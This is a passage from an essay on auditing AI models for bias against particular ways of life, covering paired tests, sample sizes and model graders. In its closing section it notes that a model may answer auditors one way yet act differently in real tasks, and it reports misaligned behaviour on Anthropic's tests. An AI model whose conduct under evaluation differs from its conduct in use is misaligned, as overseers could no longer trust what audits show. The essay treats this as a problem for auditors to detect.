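Outsiders can comment on either document, but each company decides what goes into its own. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz first asks how and when the constitution will be amended, a question that applies to any constitution. If people think a passage will lead models to misjudge their community, they need to know whom to tell and whether anyone has to answer.

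### Anthropic's talks with religious groups

Anthropic has begun to consult some communities directly. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its discussions in 2026 with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and to learn from traditions that have thought for centuries about how people develop good character. It says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition.

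The talks have already led to an experiment. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants repeatedly discussed how a mentor can help someone stay true to their values under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. In versions where the reminder was built into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company does not yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

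The experiment tests whether Claude keeps to the values it already has. It does not show that Claude treats Muslims or Carmelites any differently. Anthropic says only that the conversations "might inform" its constitution, the values it trains into Claude, and the behaviour it tests. Unlike the participants in 2023, the people consulted did not vote. Anthropic chose whom to invite and will decide which advice to follow.

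The choice of participants also matters. Scholars and clergy can explain a tradition's reasons far better than a random sample could, but Okin's objection to consulting only elders applies to them too. A theologian may explain obedience well without knowing what a nineteen-year-old novice would ask a chatbot. Small sects without scholars, and ways of life that are not religious, may have no one a company would think to invite. Anthropic plans to talk to more groups, including lawyers, psychologists, writers and civic institutions.

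Ordinary members could contribute most by helping to choose which behaviour to test. CIP learned from its projects that people readily agree on abstract values before they have worked out what they need, and it now suggests starting with specific questions that existing models get wrong for a community. A novice, a former novice and a sister who has lived in the convent for forty years might never agree on a principle about obedience, but each could bring a model's reply that misjudged them, and a developer could check whether the next model gave the same reply.

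## How to audit a model for parochial judgments

A single reply that misjudges a novice may be a fluke. To find out whether a model regularly gives people's reasons less weight because of how they live, an auditor has to ask it many questions in matched versions and compare the answers. Developers already run similar tests on political questions.

### Paired tests from politics

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair sought the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as one request about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both sides got equally good help, whether the replies acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. The scores for equal help were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet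 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The ranking partly reflects the set-up, because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In one set, which comes close to the believer's situation, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?" and the most conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies for five faults, two of which would be just as useful in an audit of ways of life. User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint in ways that go beyond factual disagreement, for example by putting their words in scare quotes. Asymmetric coverage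 means stressing one legitimate perspective and leaving out others. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and more on charged ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of the company's earlier models.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. A small community could learn almost nothing about its own treatment from a similar estimate of how often replies dismiss people's ways of life. If one reply in 100,000 went to its members and all of those replies were dismissive, the overall rate would be only 0.001 percent.

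A test for political bias can compare how a model treats a Democrat and a Republican, but many ways of life, such as living in a convent, have no opposite. An audit therefore needs to choose a comparison for each scenario, and the most useful one is a familiar way of life with similar sacrifices and risks.

### A procedure

1. Choose communities that differ in size, reputation and how much outsiders have written about them. Choose decisions that models actually influence, such as personal advice, hiring and moderation.
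2. Write the scenarios with current and former members, who know what people in the community really ask.
3. Run a disclosure test, putting each scenario to the model with and without the way of life. Add a third version with an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as owning a bicycle, because any extra text can shift an answer.
4. Write a control version about a familiar life with the same costs and risks.
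5. Repeat the comparison in several tasks.
6. Ask members, former members and outsiders to judge the answers.

Some scenarios should call for alarm, such as the one about the frightened fifteen-year-old whose parents have arranged her marriage. Without such scenarios, a model could pass by approving of everything. AllFaith's developers selected for a large gap. To avoid doing the same, the auditor should fix the scenarios and the number of answers before seeing any results.

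The auditor can also run each scenario twice, once with the community's own name for itself and once with the name newspapers use, to see how much the label affects the model's reaction.

### The sect and the army

Suppose the believer with the university place is 19 and plans to turn it down, marry within a strict church and stay. Enlisting in the army is a good control because most people respect that choice, even though it involves similar sacrifices. A recruit also gives up university for years, accepts obedience, lives among people who share a strict code and cannot easily leave. An auditor can test for a double standard by counting how often the model treats the two choices differently.

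The two choices don't match exactly, because enlistment ends on a known date and marriage is supposed to last for life. Soldiers may die, and a married couple may have children who would suffer if one parent left. Both versions of the scenario can narrow these differences by stating that the user has savings, has talked to people who left, and could apply to university again in six years. A second control helps with the remaining differences by describing someone who plans to marry at 19 and stay in their home town, without mentioning a church.

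The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| The user would turn down university to | Model recommends university |
| --- | --- |
| marry at 19 within a strict church | 80% |
| marry at 19, with no church mentioned | 75% |
| enlist in the army | 50% |

The model recommends university to the believer 30 percentage points more often than to the recruit. It also recommends it to the couple with no church 25 points more often than to the recruit, so it is reacting mainly to early marriage. There may be a reason for this advice that outsiders can recognise, such as the risk of depending on a spouse's income. The auditor can check by adding that both partners will have paid work. If the 25-point gap disappears, that risk explains it. Otherwise, the model seems to treat early marriage as a mistake whatever the circumstances.

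Another pair of versions can include family pressure. In one, the believer's father says he will be ashamed if they leave, and in the other, the recruit's father, a retired sergeant, says he will be ashamed if they don't enlist. A fair model would respond to both users with a question about whether they are choosing freely. If only the believer gets that question, the model is applying a double standard, even if the question is sensible.

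A forced choice doesn't allow answer B, so the auditor should also collect ordinary replies and record whether each one presents staying as a reasonable option, asks what the user wants, suggests a psychological problem, or declines to engage. Before people rate the tone of the replies, the auditor can replace "church" and "army" with "the group" so that raters' feelings about those institutions affect the scores less.

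### Changing the task

Models' preferences shift with the task, so a model that advises a believer fairly may still judge a former monk's job application unfairly. A hiring test needs two applications that differ only in that one lists six years in a monastery and the other six years in the army. To test content moderation, the auditor could compare how the model treats a sermon on obedience and a drill instructor's speech.

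A model's apparent bias can depend on the scenario used to test it. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) had four models decide whom a robot should help first when both sides faced comparable harm. In one scenario, a chief executive and a homeless patient both needed a rehabilitation session, and whoever missed it risked a setback in mobility. In another, a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed a new ticket. GPT-4o always chose the homeless patient in 9 of the 16 combinations of language and prompt in the first scenario, but always chose the celebrity in 14 of the 16 in the second. An auditor who ran only the first scenario might have concluded that GPT-4o favours people with low status.

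Ng and Kasneci mainly asked whether models vary their choices by country as people do. They used nine scenarios, four countries with their main languages and four prompt styles, and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions. They compared the results with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. People in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico all leaned towards saving the many over the few, the young over the old and people of higher status over people of lower status, but to different degrees.

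For each pair of countries, the researchers checked whether the model's preference was stronger in the country where people's preference was stronger. They scored a matching order as +1, a reversed order as −1 and a tie as 0, then averaged the scores. The average was +0.086, close to chance. When the choice was between many people and few, 48 percent of the results showed no difference between countries. For English and Spanish, about 31 percent of the results had both the expected order and the expected leaning, compared with 17 to 19 percent for Chinese and Japanese.

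Telling the model which country it was in did not improve the average. Also asking it to reason step by step lowered the average to −0.079, and adding a description of local tendencies raised it to +0.319. But that last prompt gave the model part of the answer, and it made results worse for choices between many and few.

The benchmark is also questionable, because people's views about deaths in car crashes may not carry over to missed therapy sessions. Each combination of dilemma and setting had only one scenario, and all four models are now old. Ng and Kasneci describe the national preferences but do not want robots to copy them. This is wise, because a public that favours executives over homeless patients is a poor guide to how robots should treat those patients.

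Two parts of the design would work well for testing judgments about ways of life. Both sides face comparable harm, so a model's preference for one is harder to explain by the stakes. The scoring also distinguishes a model that ignores differences between groups from one that gets them backwards. A model that gives every religious user the same advice about obedience probably needs more knowledge, whereas one that gives Carmelites advice suited to Methodists, and vice versa, has learned something false.

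### How many answers to collect

Models vary their answers, so a small gap between two versions may be luck. Suppose a model recommends university to 50 percent of recruits and 60 percent of believers. The number of answers needed in each version to detect such a gap is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real gap. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. Collecting 400 answers per version leaves room for a few unusable ones.

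Smaller gaps take far more data to detect. Distinguishing 75 from 80 percent in the invented marriage results would take about 1,090 answers per version, while about ten per version would probably have revealed how sharply Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its advice on social invitations when users mentioned autism.

The formula assumes independent answers. Asking one question 400 times measures the model's response to that one question very precisely and says little about believers in general. If answers to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, then 20 answers to each of 20 scenarios contain as much information as

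400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 138

independent answers. Four answers to each of 100 scenarios would be worth about 308. Using the same scenarios in both versions recovers some of the loss, because each scenario is then its own comparison.

#### Testing many communities

An auditor who tests 20 communities at the usual 5 percent level will get at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

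even if the model treats all of them fairly. Testing each community in five tasks makes 100 comparisons, and about five of them would look significant by luck. A newspaper could then report that a model despises beekeepers.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 communities, the threshold would be 0.25 percent, and detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent would take about 730 answers per version instead of 384. Auditors can also retest every flagged community with new scenarios. A community with no real shift would be flagged in both rounds once in 400 times, so the chance of at least one such false alarm among 20 communities would be about 5 percent. But a real shift of ten points would be flagged in both rounds only 64 percent of the time, because each round has an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

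Auditors should pay as much attention to missed problems as to false alarms. If a model shifted its advice by ten points for all 20 communities, a single round with 80 percent power to detect a shift that size would miss four of them on average. A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't rule out a problem. The auditor should report the range of gaps consistent with the data, so that a community can see whether "no difference found" rules out a gap of three points or only one of 20.

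### Comparing answers with what members think

A gap between believers and recruits shows that the model treats them differently, but not whether it understands believers. To judge that, the auditor needs members' own views. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures for answers that are supposed to present a range of views. Coverage is the share of people's defensible views that the answer mentions. Validity is the share of views in the answer that people recognise as defensible.

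Suppose members and former members name eight defensible views about turning down university. The model presents five views, and four of them match. Its coverage is 4/8, or 50 percent, and its validity is 4/5, or 80 percent. Listing every imaginable view would raise coverage but lower validity, while presenting a single matching view would give 100 percent validity but only 12.5 percent coverage. Paraphrases of one view should count once. Members also have to decide what counts as a match, since "she wants to stay near her mother" and "she cannot imagine independence" may look alike to a program.

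#### Movement towards the group

If a user asks the model to answer from the community's perspective, the auditor can check whether its answers move closer to the community's real ones. A common measure is total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of percentages and halves the sum:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

It is 0 when the two sets of answers match exactly and 1 when they have no answer in common. The next table uses invented figures for advice to the believer.

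| | Stay | Ask the university to hold the place | Go now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Model by default | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Model told to answer as a member | 90% | 10% | 0% |

By default, the model's distance from members is ½ × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.5. After the instruction, it is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), which is also 0.5. Wu and Bodhwani measure progress by subtracting the second distance from the first, which gives zero here. The model changed its advice completely but came no closer to what members think, because it replaced the outsiders' default with a caricature.

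#### Two ways a good score can mislead

Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which a model gets a perfect score despite large errors. Suppose a community has equal numbers of men and women, and 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women would advise the believer to stay. The model advises staying 20 percent of the time when imitating the men and 80 percent of the time when imitating the women. Overall, both the members and the model advise staying half of the time, so the distance is 0, but within each group it is 0.6. The model has swapped the women's doubts and the men's confidence, which could matter a great deal to a young woman asking whether others like her have hesitated.

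A model can have a low distance from a group and still miss one of its views. The model in the earlier example never gives an answer chosen by one person in ten, yet its distance from the group is only 0.1. The auditor can catch this by listing every answer that people gave and the model did not. If a model gave an answer 10 percent of the time, the chance of not seeing it in 30 replies would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so its absence is fair evidence of a gap. Likewise, an auditor who interviews ten members has about a 35 percent chance of missing a view held by one in ten, and interviewing 30 lowers that to about 4 percent.

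The human percentages are estimates too. With 30 randomly chosen members of a large community, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Interviewing 200 nuns from an order of 600 would reduce that to about 6 points, partly because the sample contains a third of the order. The auditor should also report how they obtained the model's percentages. The probabilities a model assigns to the options, the answers it writes and its own estimate of how often it would give each answer can all differ.

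### When a model is the judge

Developers increasingly use another model to grade the thousands of replies an audit has to cover. Model graders are fast and consistent. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of even-handedness judgments, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and human raters may disagree because one of them noticed something the others missed.

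Even capable graders can differ about what counts as a good answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded neutral but only observed that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. If a nun asks for help preparing for her vows and is told only that people have many perspectives on religious life, she has received no help, and a judge that rewards a neutral tone would miss this.

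A judge may also share the outlook the audit is meant to detect. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared how 23 openly available models and 971 people rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people.

Telling the judge to answer as a member of a group did not reliably fix this. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the texts' offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average. Post-trained models raised their scores by 0.080 when told to answer as a Black person, which moved them further from Black raters' actual scores. The same models raised their scores by 0.039 when told to answer as a woman, though women's ratings barely differed from the average. Base models generally moved closer to every group's ratings, so post-training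 may be the cause.

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps for majority groups and hurts for minorities. Their education results don't quite fit that summary, because the instruction helped for people with only a high-school education and hurt for people with graduate degrees. The effects were also small on the other two tasks. But they are right to advise that telling a model to imitate a group does not replace recruiting the group's members. A model asked to judge as a Carmelite nun would probably have even less information to draw on than one asked to judge as a woman.

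Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, looked for prejudice in how models judge prejudice, which they call second-order bias. They showed models 2,457 biased texts about groups such as Muslims, women and disabled people, and asked them to describe someone who would find each text acceptable and, in a separate test, someone who would not. The prompts contained no information about any such person, so only "Unknown" counted as correct.

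A model's score was the share of replies that described somebody, multiplied by the average number of characteristics in those descriptions. GPT-5.1 with reasoning scored 5.33 on the acceptance test, because it described somebody in 83 percent of replies and gave about six characteristics on average. OLMo 3.1 with reasoning scored 0.02. Reasoning lowered some models' scores and raised others'.

This scoring is severe. A model that guesses that a Muslim would reject an anti-Muslim text gets the same penalty as one that makes an insulting guess, and a model that lists more details is penalized more. The prompts also asked for a description, though they allowed "Unknown". Stressing that option substantially lowered the GPT models' penalties, but most models still made some guesses.

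For texts attacking Muslims, 44 percent of responses described a Muslim as the person who would accept the text, which is hard to excuse on any of these grounds. An auditor could adapt this into a screening test. Before letting a model judge replies to nuns, the auditor could show it insulting remarks about convents and check whether it describes nuns as agreeing with them.

#### Checking the judge against people

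*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can stand in for a human rater. It calculates how well three people's ratings of each item agree, then replaces one person's rating with the model's and calculates agreement again, repeating this on many random samples. The model passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10 percent. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with the default prompt and 95 with each model's best prompt.

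About 100 items are often enough, and different people can rate different items, which suits a small community. For example, 15 members could each rate 20 replies, giving three ratings for each of 100 replies.

The auditor should run the check separately for each group. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller one. They saw the same problem in DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. Four models passed on the pooled ratings, but only one passed in all 13 groups of raters.

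The test is meaningless when people hardly agree among themselves, because a model that answers at random can then pass it. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If members of a sect agree less than that about whether a reply is respectful, no single judge can represent them. The auditor could still let a model check simple points, such as whether a reply mentions an interest-free way to buy a house, and leave questions of tone to people.

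### What an audit cannot settle

Suppose the audit finds that a model asks believers about family pressure twice as often as it asks recruits. Some believers may be grateful for the question and others insulted, much as autistic adults disagreed about cautious advice. Collecting more of the model's answers would give a more precise estimate of the difference, but wouldn't show whether it is considerate or demeaning. A vote among believers would repeat the problem of outvoted minorities within their community. The auditor can report how many found the question helpful, how many found it demeaning and what reasons they gave. A developer might then have the model put the question to everyone facing a binding choice, including recruits.

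An audit also cannot establish who speaks for a community. Leaders who arrange the interviews will probably choose people they trust, and a young woman may not criticise a reply in front of her aunt. Former members can speak more freely, but those who agree to take part may be the ones who had the worst experiences. Reporting the judgments of elders, younger members and former members separately is better than averaging them, though in a group of 60 people a table by age and sex could identify someone. Some communities will refuse to take part. The auditor could still compare the model's answers about their members with its answers about recruits, since that needs no insider to judge the answers. But the auditor could not say whether the model had described their lives accurately.

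The hardest problem in an audit is that a model may act differently from how it answers. Anthropic's political test covered one reply to one short request, OpenAI's excluded web search, and Ng and Kasneci's robots existed only in text. A model may describe monastic life as valuable experience when an auditor asks, yet reject a monk's application when an employer asks it to find candidates with continuous employment. To test for this, the auditor would have to give the model invented applications and the tools a recruiter uses, then count whom it shortlists, ignoring its explanations. The result would apply only to that model with those instructions, so an employer who changed either would need a new test.
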